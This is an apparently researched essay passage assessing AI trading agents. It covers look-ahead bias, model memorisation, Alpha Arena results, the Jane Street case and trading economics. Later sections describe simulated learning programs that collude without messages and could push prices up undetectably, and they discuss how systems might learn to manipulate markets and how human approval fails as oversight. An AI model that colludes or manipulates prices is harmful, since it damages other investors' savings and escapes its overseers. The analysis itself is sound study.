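The cheapest way to test an agent is to replay past years, but look-ahead bias is hard to keep out. News is one way it can enter. Suppose a company reports its results at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the New York market closes. If a researcher matches headlines to closing prices by date, the simulated trader will buy at that day's close, a price set before the news came out.

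Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points a trade in 2026. When Wang gave the rule each headline only after it was published and let it trade at the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points a trade.

The choice of shares can also leak information about the future. Wang's 56 companies are the largest in 2026, and nobody could have known in January 2020 which companies those would be. An investor who held them all equally would have gained 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

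A further problem with language models is that their training text may describe what happened next. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, how particular shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual movements was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which Wang could not distinguish from zero.

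Researchers have three remedies, and each has a cost:

- **Live trading** rules out hindsight, but each day happens only once, so nobody can rerun the test for a model that comes out next year.
- **Masking** replaces company names with codes, dates with day numbers and prices with an index that starts at 100. A model might still recognise a famous crash from its shape.
- **Testing after the training data ends** is clean, but for a new model it leaves only a few months of one market.

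Wang used all but the first. Showing GPT-5.6 Luna the real names did not improve its forecasts, even though it remembered the period. Across the models, the main difference in runs with real names was that the models held more shares.

Memory did matter in Wang's second study, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), which tested trading around 598 earnings announcements. Given only a company's ticker symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna predicted the direction of the share's movement correctly 59.2% of the time before its training data ended and 53.3% afterwards. The later figure is probably no better than guessing. If about 150 of the announcements came after the cutoff, luck alone would typically move the accuracy by 4 points. For the same reason, the gap between the two figures is weak evidence by itself. But an agent based on Google's Gemini showed a similar pattern, earning 32.6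 basis points per announcement before its cutoff and losing 25.5 after it when it could see the names.

Many published results have not had this scrutiny. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of FinMem, an agent whose reported 23% gain on Microsoft shares became a 22% loss when other researchers retested it over a slightly different period and included trading costs. Costs alone can decide the result, since a round trip that costs 10 to 20 basis points takes 25 to 50 percentage points a year from an agent that trades every day. Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of the 80 studies that tested a complete trading agent reported trading costs.

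### Alpha Arena and the arithmetic of luck

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research firm Nof1, avoided hindsight by having models trade live markets with real money. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each received $10,000 and the same instructions. They could bet on or against six cryptocurrencies, hold a position or close it, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Intinsight's blog post *The New AI Trading War* (2025) reports that they had no access to news, so the season tested how they read prices more than what they knew about the world.

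ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek V3.1 with $10,489. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 lost between 42% and 59%. The six models' combined balance fell from $60,000 to about $42,300, while Bitcoin's price ended the contest close to where it started.

The lead changed a great deal during the competition. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* reports that DeepSeek had $22,031 after nine days, a gain of 120%. It lost more than half of that in the remaining week. The coins' prices moved far less, so the models must have been borrowing heavily, which magnifies the effects of both luck and skill.

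How long it takes to tell luck from skill depends on the Sharpe ratio. Suppose a strategy earns m a year above the risk-free rate on average, with volatility σ. Over T years, luck typically shifts the measured average by σ/√T. Dividing the average by that amount gives a score:

score = m ÷ (σ/√T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

Statisticians usually ask for a score of about 2, which a strategy with no skill reaches about once in 44 tries. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which most fund managers would be happy with, takes four years to reach that score.

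| Length of the test | Sharpe ratio needed for a score of 2 |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 10.2 |
| 30 days | 7.0 |
| 50 trading days | 4.5 |
| One year | 2.0 |
| Four years | 1.0 |
| Sixteen years | 0.5 |

Even those figures are too lenient for a contest, because people single out the winner after seeing the results. If six models have no skill and their results are independent, the chance that at least one scores above 2 is 13%. With 21 models, it is 38%.

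By the same arithmetic, firms that trade quickly can test their models sooner. A market maker whose profits are steady enough for a Sharpe ratio of 10 can find out within two weeks whether a change to its model works, while an agent that holds shares for weeks at a time might need years.

Alpha Arena's next round, season 1.5, moved to American shares. CYSF's *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project that used the contest's data, lists eight models and says the round ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025. According to ForkLog, Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four categories of the contest. GPT-5.1 came second and Gemini 3 third. Qwen3-Max, the winner a month earlier, was not in the top three. Grok's four profitable accounts are better evidence than one, but they are far from independent tests because the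 same model traded the same market over the same two weeks.

### Longer tests in live markets

Yu and colleagues ran 21 models with pretend money for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each day, a model read recent prices and news, then divided its account between cash and shares in 15 large American companies. All 21 made money, returning between 1.8% and 6.3%, with an average of 3.6%. The S&P 500 rose about 5% over the same period, and only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 clearly did better. GPT-4.1 had the highest Sharpe ratio, 2.64, which over 50 days gives a score of only 1.2.

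Yu and colleagues argue that the models were not guessing at random, because their returns generally fell when the researchers carried out each decision several days late. For shares, however, a two-day delay slightly raised the average return. If the decisions contained information that other traders were about to discover, a delay should have lowered it. A model's rank on LMArena, where people vote on which chatbot gives better answers, was also almost uncorrelated with its return on shares (the correlation was 0.05).

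Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, compared the effects of agent design and model choice. In August and September 2025 they tested four designs, each with five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether. One design was a single agent with a memory. Another copied a trading firm, with analysts who debate, a trader who decides and a risk manager who checks. The paper concludes that agents can consistently beat buying and holding, but its own Tesla results contradict this, since the shares rose 46.9% and the best agent made 40.8%.

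That agent did have a higher Sharpe ratio than Tesla itself, 6.47 against 6.00. Over two months, 6.47 gives a score of about 2.6, but holding Tesla, which takes no trading skill, scores 2.4. A high score shows only that a return was probably not luck. To show that a trader has skill, the formula has to use alpha, the part of the return that market movements don't explain.

A third design, which used sixteen sub-agents to imitate a hedge fund, had exactly the same return on each asset with all five models, so the models' knowledge can hardly have influenced the results. It lost 29.15% on Tesla, close to the loss from betting against the share every day. Qian and colleagues report that it kept betting on falling prices while the news was mostly optimistic.

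Zhao and colleagues tested newer models from 13 April to 13 May 2026: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. The agents traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 American shares with simulated money, making decisions every four hours. Over the month, pairs of models swapped places in the ranking by return between 19 and 29 times, depending on the agent's design, while the ranking by how well they used their tools never changed. A month of returns was a poor measure of how well the agents worked. Among the agents with extra tools, Grok 4.20 had the highest return and the lowest score for tool use.

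### Beta without alpha

Wang replayed past markets instead of trading live, which provided more data. Six models traded the same 56 companies through a rising market (January to November 2026), a falling one (2022) and the pandemic crash and recovery (2020). The table shows average returns in the runs with masked names.

| Trader | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
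| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |

Every agent lost less than the market in 2022, at least partly because they had kept much of their money in cash. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had a beta of 0.29 that year, lost 3.7%. An investor with 29% of an account in the index fund and the rest in cash would have lost about 5.4% before interest.

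The agents timed the market poorly. In 2020 they held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. The trend-following rule, which makes no forecast and uses no knowledge of any company, beat all six models in both 2020 and 2026.

Wang ran 91 tests, and none had an alpha statistically distinguishable from zero. That alone is weak evidence, because the standard error of alpha over one year was about 7.2 percentage points, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% to be statistically significant. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, so any average edge was probably small. Wang also replaced the share in each trade with a random one from the same industry on the same day, and the random choices did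 about as well as the agents' own.

Removing the headlines made no measurable difference to the agents' returns, and neither did replacing them with headlines about other companies. This may not conflict with Lopez-Lira and Tang's profits from scoring headlines, because those came disproportionately from small companies and Wang's agents traded only the largest ones.

The study of earnings announcements bears most directly on step 4 of the opening argument, that one model has to hold related facts together. Wang had agents reason in stages about what investors expected, how competitors' results had gone, how heavily traders were selling the share short, and whether the company's executives had been buying or selling. Adding these inputs one at a time changed little. The agents mostly bought, and none did reliably better than a rule that bought before every announcement. A logistic regression,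 a simple statistical formula, had a higher alpha than the staged agent in every comparison. A second test covered 409 share-price falls of 3% or more on bad news. The Gemini agent bought after 96% of them, and no agent's choices beat buying after every fall.

In these tests, one model considered many kinds of facts together, in shares that could absorb large sums. But the facts were all public, and professional traders had usually acted on them first. Wang concludes that builders should supply the edge themselves, through private data or a tested forecast, and use the model to trade on it. The agents followed instructions well. When GPT-5.6 Luna was given a single instruction to keep 30% of the account in cash when markets looked risky, the share of its money in stocks fell by 30 percentage points.

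These results don't settle what better models could do. By autumn 2026, the developers of all the tested models had released stronger ones. Wang's six models were small or mid-sized, had one short prompt and no tools, and made a decision only once a week. A trading firm that trains its own models on its own data would be testing something quite different.

### Winning a tournament and beating a price

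AI systems have done much better at forecasting events. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, runs a regular tournament called the Metaculus Cup, with questions on subjects such as politics and economics. A system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 round. An AI system was reported in September 2026 to have won the Cup.

This is evidence that wide knowledge and careful reasoning produce good forecasts, but whether those forecasts make money depends on whom the forecaster has to beat. A Metaculus tournament uses a logarithmic score to reward entrants for giving a higher probability to what happened than other entrants did. A trader has to forecast better than the market price, which already combines the opinions of everyone who has put money on the question.

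Suppose the true chance of an interest rate cut is 60%. The other entrants in a tournament say 45%, while a contract that pays $1 if the cut happens sells for 58 cents. An entrant who says 60% gains, on average,

100 × [0.6 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.45) + 0.4 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.55)] = 4.5 points

over the others. An entrant who just copies the market's 58% gains 4.4 points, nearly as many, and can't make any money by trading on it.

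Replacing the other entrants' 45% with the market price gives the better forecaster's advantage over the market, which is 0.08 points. A trader who bet the ideal fraction of an account on each such question would therefore grow the account by about 0.08% per question, before costs. If the cheapest available contract cost 60 cents instead of 58, the trader would gain nothing.

A good forecaster can lose money by giving its own forecast too much weight. Suppose an AI system's estimates are typically off by 5 percentage points and the market's by 3, and that the errors are independent. If the system estimates 70% and the market price implies 58%, the best combined estimate gives the price nearly three times as much weight and comes out at about 61%. Buying is still slightly profitable, but a system that relied on its 70% estimate would stake 29% of its account, when the right stake is about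 8%. Repeated bets of that size would shrink the account by about 1.6% per bet over the long run.

Yu and colleagues' test included a market of this kind. On Polymarket, where people trade contracts on future events, the same 21 models divided their pretend money among ten questions, such as whether the United States would enter a recession in 2025. Seventeen of the 21 lost money, and the median loss was 22%. On 13 October most of them switched together from betting against a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine that year to betting on one, and did not profit from the change. Ten questions over 50 days are too few to prove that the models forecast worse than the market, and their losses were not independent, since the models read similar news and often made the same bets. Still, GPT-4.1, which had the best return on shares, lost 34% on Polymarket.

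A tournament winner's forecasts are most likely to make money in markets where few skilled people trade, such as a new contract on an obscure question. The price there is easier to beat, but the possible profits are small, and a large order would soon move the price to the forecaster's own estimate.

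## What the cases share, and which pattern a superhuman trader would follow

The seven cases compare as follows on information source, horizon, capacity and the need for a single model to combine the information.

| Case | Source | Horizon | Capacity | Did one model have to join it up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite car counts | The outside world | About three days | Enough for a small team | No, a short linear equation |
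| Frost, oil tanks and tankers | The outside world | A night to three weeks | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year for the oil figure | Rarely, but yes when oil fell below zero |
| News | Public text, plus general knowledge from training | Minutes to two days | Small, mostly in small companies | Not for headlines, but yes for the false tweet |
| Speed races | Exchanges | Microseconds | Roughly $5 billion a year for all the world's shares | No, one price and a rule |
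| Order-book forecasts | Exchanges | Under a second to minutes | Tiny per trade, large across thousands of markets | One network for many shares, but of order books only |
| Medallion | Past prices, later also accounts and news | A day to two weeks | About $10 billion | One model for all markets; its range is unknown |
| Language models | Public prices and news | Hours to weeks | Unknown, since no reliable edge has appeared | The models joined facts up and gained no alpha |

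The cases that earned billions relied on prices and orders, at least at first. Information from outside the market earned less per use. None of the seven cases had a model that made a steady profit by connecting distant facts, though connecting them mattered on a few unusual days.

However, the sample probably leans towards narrow methods, because researchers can study a trade only if they can reproduce it, and a linear equation is much easier to reproduce than a person's judgement. A firm that profited from a model combining many kinds of information would also have good reason to keep it secret. The table leaves out people who bet on whole economies, such as George Soros, whose fund made about $1 billion in 1992 by betting that Britain could not hold up the value of the pound. That bet depended on German interest rates, the British recession and what British politicians would tolerate.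 The cases are therefore good evidence that narrow trading can be very profitable, but much weaker evidence that wide trading can't be.

### What a wider trader gains

Suppose a firm runs 100 signals, and rivals take away a quarter of each signal's profit every year. To keep its total profit steady, the firm has to find the equivalent of 25 new signals a year. It can search the order books for them, but its rivals are searching the same records.

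A firm with more kinds of data has more combinations to test. Ten datasets make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. Any pair might contain an effect like the one in the copper example, where a port strike changes what rising stocks mean, but nearly all of them will contain none. If the firm tests every pair and accepts any result that would occur by chance one time in a thousand, it will accept about 500 false signals. If there are also 100 real effects and the tests find them all, only about one accepted signal in six will be real.

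Now suppose somebody who understands the data throws out 99% of the pairs as implausible before testing, and loses 20 of the real effects by mistake. Testing the rest would produce about five false signals by chance and 80 real ones. Judging which pairs are plausible takes something close to a world model, for a person or a machine. This seems a better reason for broad knowledge than anything in Minsky's remark about what things are worth, and it applies to research, before any trade.

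The cube rule from the Medallion section, by which ten times the edge earns a thousand times the profit, gives a firm another reason to collect many kinds of data. Suppose a firm has two independent forecasts, each predicting a move of 10 basis points up or down. If they concern different shares, they earn $370 each, or $740 together. If they concern the same share, they cancel half of the time and agree the other half, when the combined 20-point edge earns about $3,000. The average is about $1,500, or twice as much. The firm only has to add the forecasts together, so this gain doesn't require a single model that uses both kinds of data.

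The rule also favours rare, large mistakes in prices over frequent small ones. Large mistakes probably last longest where few traders have all the relevant facts, as in the oil market of April 2020. These cases also have few precedents, and general knowledge helped most in reading the news when precedents were few.

Broad knowledge can also prevent losses. Capital Gains describes the Quant Quake of 2007, when computer-driven funds that had spread their money over many strategies all lost money at the same time. The strategies looked unrelated, but the same kinds of funds held all of them with borrowed money, so when one fund sold, the others had to sell too. Suppose a fund divides its money equally among ten strategies, each with a volatility of 10% a year. If the strategies are independent, the fund's volatility is only 3.2%, and it might borrow enough to raise that to 10%. If all ten then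 start to move together, its volatility rises to 32%, and a two-standard-deviation loss is 63% instead of 20%.

Each of the ten models could have been accurate about its own market. The fund lacked knowledge of who else held the same positions and how much they had borrowed, which is much narrower than knowledge of the world in general.

### How far separate models can go

A large model is too slow for a speed race, but it could study the day's trading overnight and reset the threshold in the rule a fast chip follows, or write a new rule. Short reaction times therefore limit the program that sends the orders but hardly limit the system that designs it.

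Whether separate models can simply be added depends on how often one fact changes the meaning of another. With two facts, x₁ and x₂, a share's return might follow

return = a × x₁ + b × x₂ + c × (x₁ × x₂) + noise

Two separate models can learn a and b, but only a model that sees both facts can learn c. Suppose all the quantities have a standard deviation of about 1, with a and b both 0.05 and c at 0.03. The separate models' combined prediction then has a correlation of 0.071 with the return, and the joint model's prediction has 0.077. That is only 9% higher, but by the cube rule it means 28% more profit for a firm large enough to trade at the most profitable size.

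The available evidence suggests that c is small for public facts about large companies. Wang's earnings agents, which combined several kinds of facts, did no better than a logistic regression. Even where c is large, a joint model needs only the facts that interact. A firm can build one model for copper stocks and strikes and another for order flow and types of customer. A single model of everything is better only if the interactions are too many or too hard to foresee for anyone to list them in advance.

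Small traders need broad information the least. Suppose a trader with $1 million makes ten trades of $100,000 a day, each with an edge of 10 basis points, in shares with 2% daily volatility and $1 billion of daily trading. By the square-root law, each order moves the price about 2 basis points, so the trader keeps 8, which comes to 20% a year before spreads and fees. A fund with $10 billion would have to make 100,000 such trades a day to earn the same return. The trader with $1 million can rely on one good narrow signal for as long as it lasts, if spreads and fees are low enough.

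### Living off other people's research

One objection is that speed racers and order-book forecasters free-ride on prices that better-informed people have already moved. If every trader had only narrow knowledge, there would be no such price moves to exploit, so on this view the cases show only that other people in the market can hold the broad knowledge.

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2020), in *Long-Run Growth of Financial Data Technology*, model this choice. Their investors can study what an asset will pay (fundamental data) or other people's orders (demand data). Some of those orders come from hedgers, who trade to offset risks to their other income and know nothing special about the asset. Demand data contain no information about future dividends, but they help an investor trade against the hedgers, or subtract the hedgers' orders from the price to see more clearly what informed traders know.

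An investor can learn little from order data unless other people have done research, as an invented example shows. Suppose a price is the sum of information and noise, each with a variance of 1. An investor who sees only the price can explain half of the variation in the information. If order data identify three-quarters of the noise, the remaining noise has a variance of 0.25, and the investor can explain 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%. If hardly anybody has done research, so that the information has a variance of only 0.01, the same order data raise the share the investor can explain from about 1% to about 4%.

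The 2017 draft by Farboodi and Veldkamp describes three phases as data processing gets cheaper:

1. Investors mostly study the asset, because there are few informed orders to pick out.
2. Order data become more valuable the more people use them. Each user extracts more information from the price and trades on it, which puts more information into the price for the next user to extract.
3. Both kinds of research grow in fixed proportion.

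Prices become more informative throughout, even while research into the asset itself is falling. The published paper keeps the result that investors go on processing both kinds of data in the long run. That result depends partly on a risk that data create. An investor who plans to sell tomorrow has to worry about what tomorrow's buyers will learn, and the more data those buyers process, the more the price will jump.

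The theory assumes one risky asset and a very large number of investors, none of whom can move the price alone. According to the draft, the long-run results reverse if the asset lasts for only one period. Within those limits, the theory supports half of the objection. A market does need people who study the world, and free-riding can't replace them all. But the model doesn't require any one investor to study everything. In practice, one firm measures tank shadows, another watches for frost in Florida, and prices carry their findings to everyone else.

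A superhuman free rider could upset that arrangement by taking too much. Suppose the informed traders in some market earn $2 billion a year before costs and spend $1.5 billion on research. If a free rider takes $400 million of their profit, research is still profitable. If it takes $600 million, research loses money, some of them leave, and prices contain less information for the free rider to use. Something similar happened on a small scale after satellites began counting cars at some retailers, when the number of mutual funds holding those retailers fell by about a fifth. To grow beyond this point, a trader would have to leave some profit for the researchers or do the research itself. The objection therefore has little force against a small, narrow trader but a lot against a dominant one.

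Free-riding may also get harder as more traders are machines. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, simulated traders that learn by trial and error in a market modelled on ten American shares, where prices respond to the traders' own orders. The programs found the predictable patterns and took smaller positions as their capital grew, as a trader who understood price impact would. But when there were many programs, each one's experiments added noise to the prices the others were learning from. They earned less than a trader who already understood the market would have. They also cut their positions too little as their capital grew and raised them too much as the number of competitors increased. A test on recorded prices would not show these effects.

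*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) takes the worry further. Investors can infer information from a price only if they know roughly how other people's information gets into it. Brunnermeier argues that if AI traders act on representations no human can translate, this inference breaks down, and prices become harder to read even though the machines have more information. Free-riding on prices, including passive investing in index funds, then becomes less attractive. He presents this as a speculative bad scenario and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

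His argument seems more convincing for people than for narrow machines. Sirignano and Cont's network forecast the next price move without any account of why people traded, even for shares it had never seen. A statistical trader like this needs the relation between orders and prices to stay stable, but nobody needs to be able to explain that relation. It could also become unstable if AI traders keep changing their behaviour. This has not yet been tested in a real market, though Shimao's simulations give Brunnermeier's view some support.

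If narrow traders crowd into the short term, there may be more left to find further ahead. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2021), in *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?*, started from the idea that alternative data make it easier to learn about a company's near future than its distant future, so analysts with limited time will spend more of it on the next few quarters. They tested this by comparing analysts with more and less exposure to social media data. Short-term forecasts became more informative and long-term forecasts less informative. The journal version also looks at how analysts' forecasts changed over the long run and reaches the same conclusion.

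This evidence is about analysts, who don't necessarily trade on the forecasts they publish, but it suggests where broad knowledge might be profitable. Car counts are little help in predicting whether a retailer will exist in ten years. That forecast would have to combine consumer habits, debt, management and competition. An investor could put far more money into such a trade than into a three-day one, but the money would be tied up for years. With so few trades, a superhuman long-term investor might be very hard to recognise.

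### From predicting prices to moving them

A trader who foresees that a company will double in value can buy its shares, but American rules require investors to disclose a stake above 5%, and other people will buy once they see it. If the company is worth $10 billion, a 5% stake earns $500 million when the price doubles. Someone who had foreseen demand for the company's product early enough to found it, and had kept a fifth of the shares, would own $4 billion of stock after the price doubled. A trader with a good enough model of the world would therefore often make more money by starting a company than by trading.

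Capital Gains makes a similar point using the list of the richest Americans, where the largest fortunes come from owning software companies, especially ones that sell advertising. A system that could simulate how a manager at one fund would respond to a researcher at another could use the same ability to sell both of them a car. Several founders of software companies are each worth more than the total of about $100 billion that Medallion made from trading over three decades. But founding a company takes years, staff and a legal identity, so an agent that can only send orders to a broker can't do it.

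But sending orders already acts on the world, because orders move prices. Two funds with the same forecast can do better by sending smaller orders. The earlier example of a 10-point edge applies here, with the same share and best order.

| What the funds buy | First fund earns | Second fund earns |
|---|---|---|
| Each buys half of the best order | $185 | $185 |
| The first buys all of it, the second buys half | $204 | $102 |
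| Each buys all of it | $64 | $64 |

A fund that breaks the arrangement gains $19 once. If the other fund then buys the full amount for a while, the first fund earns $121 less in each of those rounds. So two funds that remember the last round can enforce the arrangement without exchanging messages.

Gufler and colleagues summarise simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading programs learned to collude without communicating. The programs acted as informed traders and used Q-learning, a method that records how well each action has paid in each situation and increasingly repeats the best ones. Some colluded through a price trigger, which works like the retaliation in the table. Others traded too cautiously because of a bias in how they learned, which had the same effect as an agreement. Brunnermeier cites Dou, Goldstein and Ji for the possibility that such programs could jointly push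 a price up and sell at the top without anyone being able to detect it.

These results come from simulations and depend on their design. Gufler and colleagues prevented collusion in their own market by hiding past trading decisions from the programs, since a program can't punish decisions it can't see. Brunnermeier also cites work by Anand and colleagues, who found that Q-learning programs coordinate more than large language models do. Still, the programs needed only a reward and a memory to collude, not knowledge of companies. This makes the comparison with a chess engine less reassuring. A chess engine is harmless because it represents only the board, but even a narrow trader acts in a market where other people's savings are invested.

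India's case against Jane Street concerns a strategy that, if the regulator is right, would also have needed little knowledge of the world. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued its *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group*. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) summarises SEBI's accusation that four entities linked to the firm distorted the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, on 18 days between January 2023 and March 2025. Options on the index were about to expire on each of those days. An option's final payment depends on where the index ends up, so a small movement in the index on the last day can change the option's value a great deal.

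SEBI alleges that Jane Street bought bank shares and futures to hold the index up, while building a much larger options position that would gain when the index fell, and then sold the shares. According to Mint's *Jane Street gets SEBI trade logs*, SEBI's lawyer told the tribunal that the firm had bought more than 43 billion rupees of shares in two hours while selling options worth over 320 billion. If the buying held the index 0.5% too high and the firm then sold its shares 0.5% lower, it would lose about 215 million rupees on the shares. It would gain about 1.6 billion on the options if that position gained 1% for every 1% fall in the index.

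Jane Street denies manipulation and describes the trades as conventional index arbitrage, as Tiwari reports in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*. An arbitrage could involve orders much like those in a manipulation. If options prices imply an index level above what the shares cost, a trader buys the shares, sells the index through options and waits for the gap to close. But the two sides of an arbitrage should be similar in size, and 320 billion is more than seven times 43 billion. That mismatch is hard to reconcile with the firm's explanation, unless the larger figure counts the options' face value, which would overstate how much the position moved with the index.

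The firm has some reasonable defenses. Its lawyers say that the bank shares sometimes moved in the opposite direction to its positions. That doesn't rule out a failed attempt at manipulation, but it would be stronger evidence if it happened often. It also matters how SEBI chose the 18 days from more than two years of trading, because some days in a long record will look suspicious by chance. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* adds that two reviews in late 2024, one by India's National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department, reportedly found no proof that the firm's trades had moved the index to benefit its options.

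No court or tribunal has decided whether Jane Street manipulated the market. Fortune (2025) put the firm's trading gains in India at $4.3 billion, of which SEBI claimed about $570 million was unlawful. SEBI barred the firm from the market and lifted the ban after it put the disputed sum in escrow, but the firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026. Its appeal to the Securities Appellate Tribunal is about access to documents, such as order records and SEBI's correspondence with the exchange. SEBI says it has handed over what it relied on and is still investigating. *Jane Street appeal* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that the tribunal reserved its order on 21 October 2026.

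In a dispute like this, investigators can ask people what they were trying to do. A program that learned from profit alone may have no intention that anyone could find in its records. Brunnermeier suggests that the law might therefore have to base liability on outcomes and make the trader prove its innocence. That would catch more manipulation but would also make honest arbitrage riskier, because the two can look similar, as they did in the Indian case.

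Whether the system learns to manipulate prices also depends on how developers train it. A program trained on recorded prices can't learn to push the index, because its orders don't change those prices. A program trained in a live market, or in a simulator where orders move prices, could learn that some purchases earn back their cost by raising the value of its other positions. But a large fund's system has to account for price impact, or it will trade too much, and the training that teaches it to do so could also teach it to manipulate.

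### How the answer changes with money and permission

If "superhuman" means best in the world at one strategy, the narrow pattern is enough. A system that won every speed race or predicted order books better than any firm would be superhuman in roughly the way a chess engine is. It could earn billions of dollars a year without representing anything about the companies whose shares it traded.

If "superhuman" means earning more in total than anyone else, narrow strategies can't earn enough. Winning every race to trade shares first, anywhere in the world, and running a second Medallion fund would bring in about $11.6 billion a year before costs. On $1 trillion of capital that is 1.2%, less than government bonds usually pay. To use that much capital, a trader would need thousands of markets, a steady supply of new signals and some large, slow trades whose value depends on many facts together.

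The most plausible version of such a trader is a large collection of narrow models with a general system above them. The narrow models would place nearly all the orders. The general system would look for new data, reject implausible signals, detect when the models were all making the same bet, and stop them when the price of oil was about to fall below zero. People at Jane Street and Renaissance do the general system's work now. If people continue to do it, a firm could become much better at trading without building an AI that has a world model. An agent that also replaced these people would need much of their breadth of knowledge, even though few of its trades would use it.

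This is a guess about engineering as much as economics. One general model might be cheaper to maintain than thousands of small ones, and firms would then use it even for trades that didn't need it. But Wang's small and mid-sized models had broad knowledge and no edge. If a strong model earned alpha in large companies' shares for several years, after costs and without hindsight, that would be good evidence that combining facts is worth more than the seven cases suggest.

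A trading system's permissions affect its risks more than the breadth of its information does. A system that only supplies forecasts, for separate software to trade on within fixed limits, has few ways to manipulate markets, however much information it has. One that can place its own orders in shares and options could learn to move prices in one market to profit in the other, even with very little information. A firm can limit this risk without understanding the system's reasoning, for instance by blocking any combination of positions in which the options are several times larger than the shares meant to hedge them.

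Human approval of large trades is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Brunnermeier points out that people who have to approve too many trades start approving everything, and that a person who can't understand a trade can't judge it. Approval would work best for unusual actions that people understand, such as buying a warehouse's entire stock of copper or announcing something that will move a price.

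With enough capital and freedom to do anything legal, a system built to maximize profit would probably trade less than its designers expected. It would buy companies and run them, or start new ones, and use the markets mainly to raise money.
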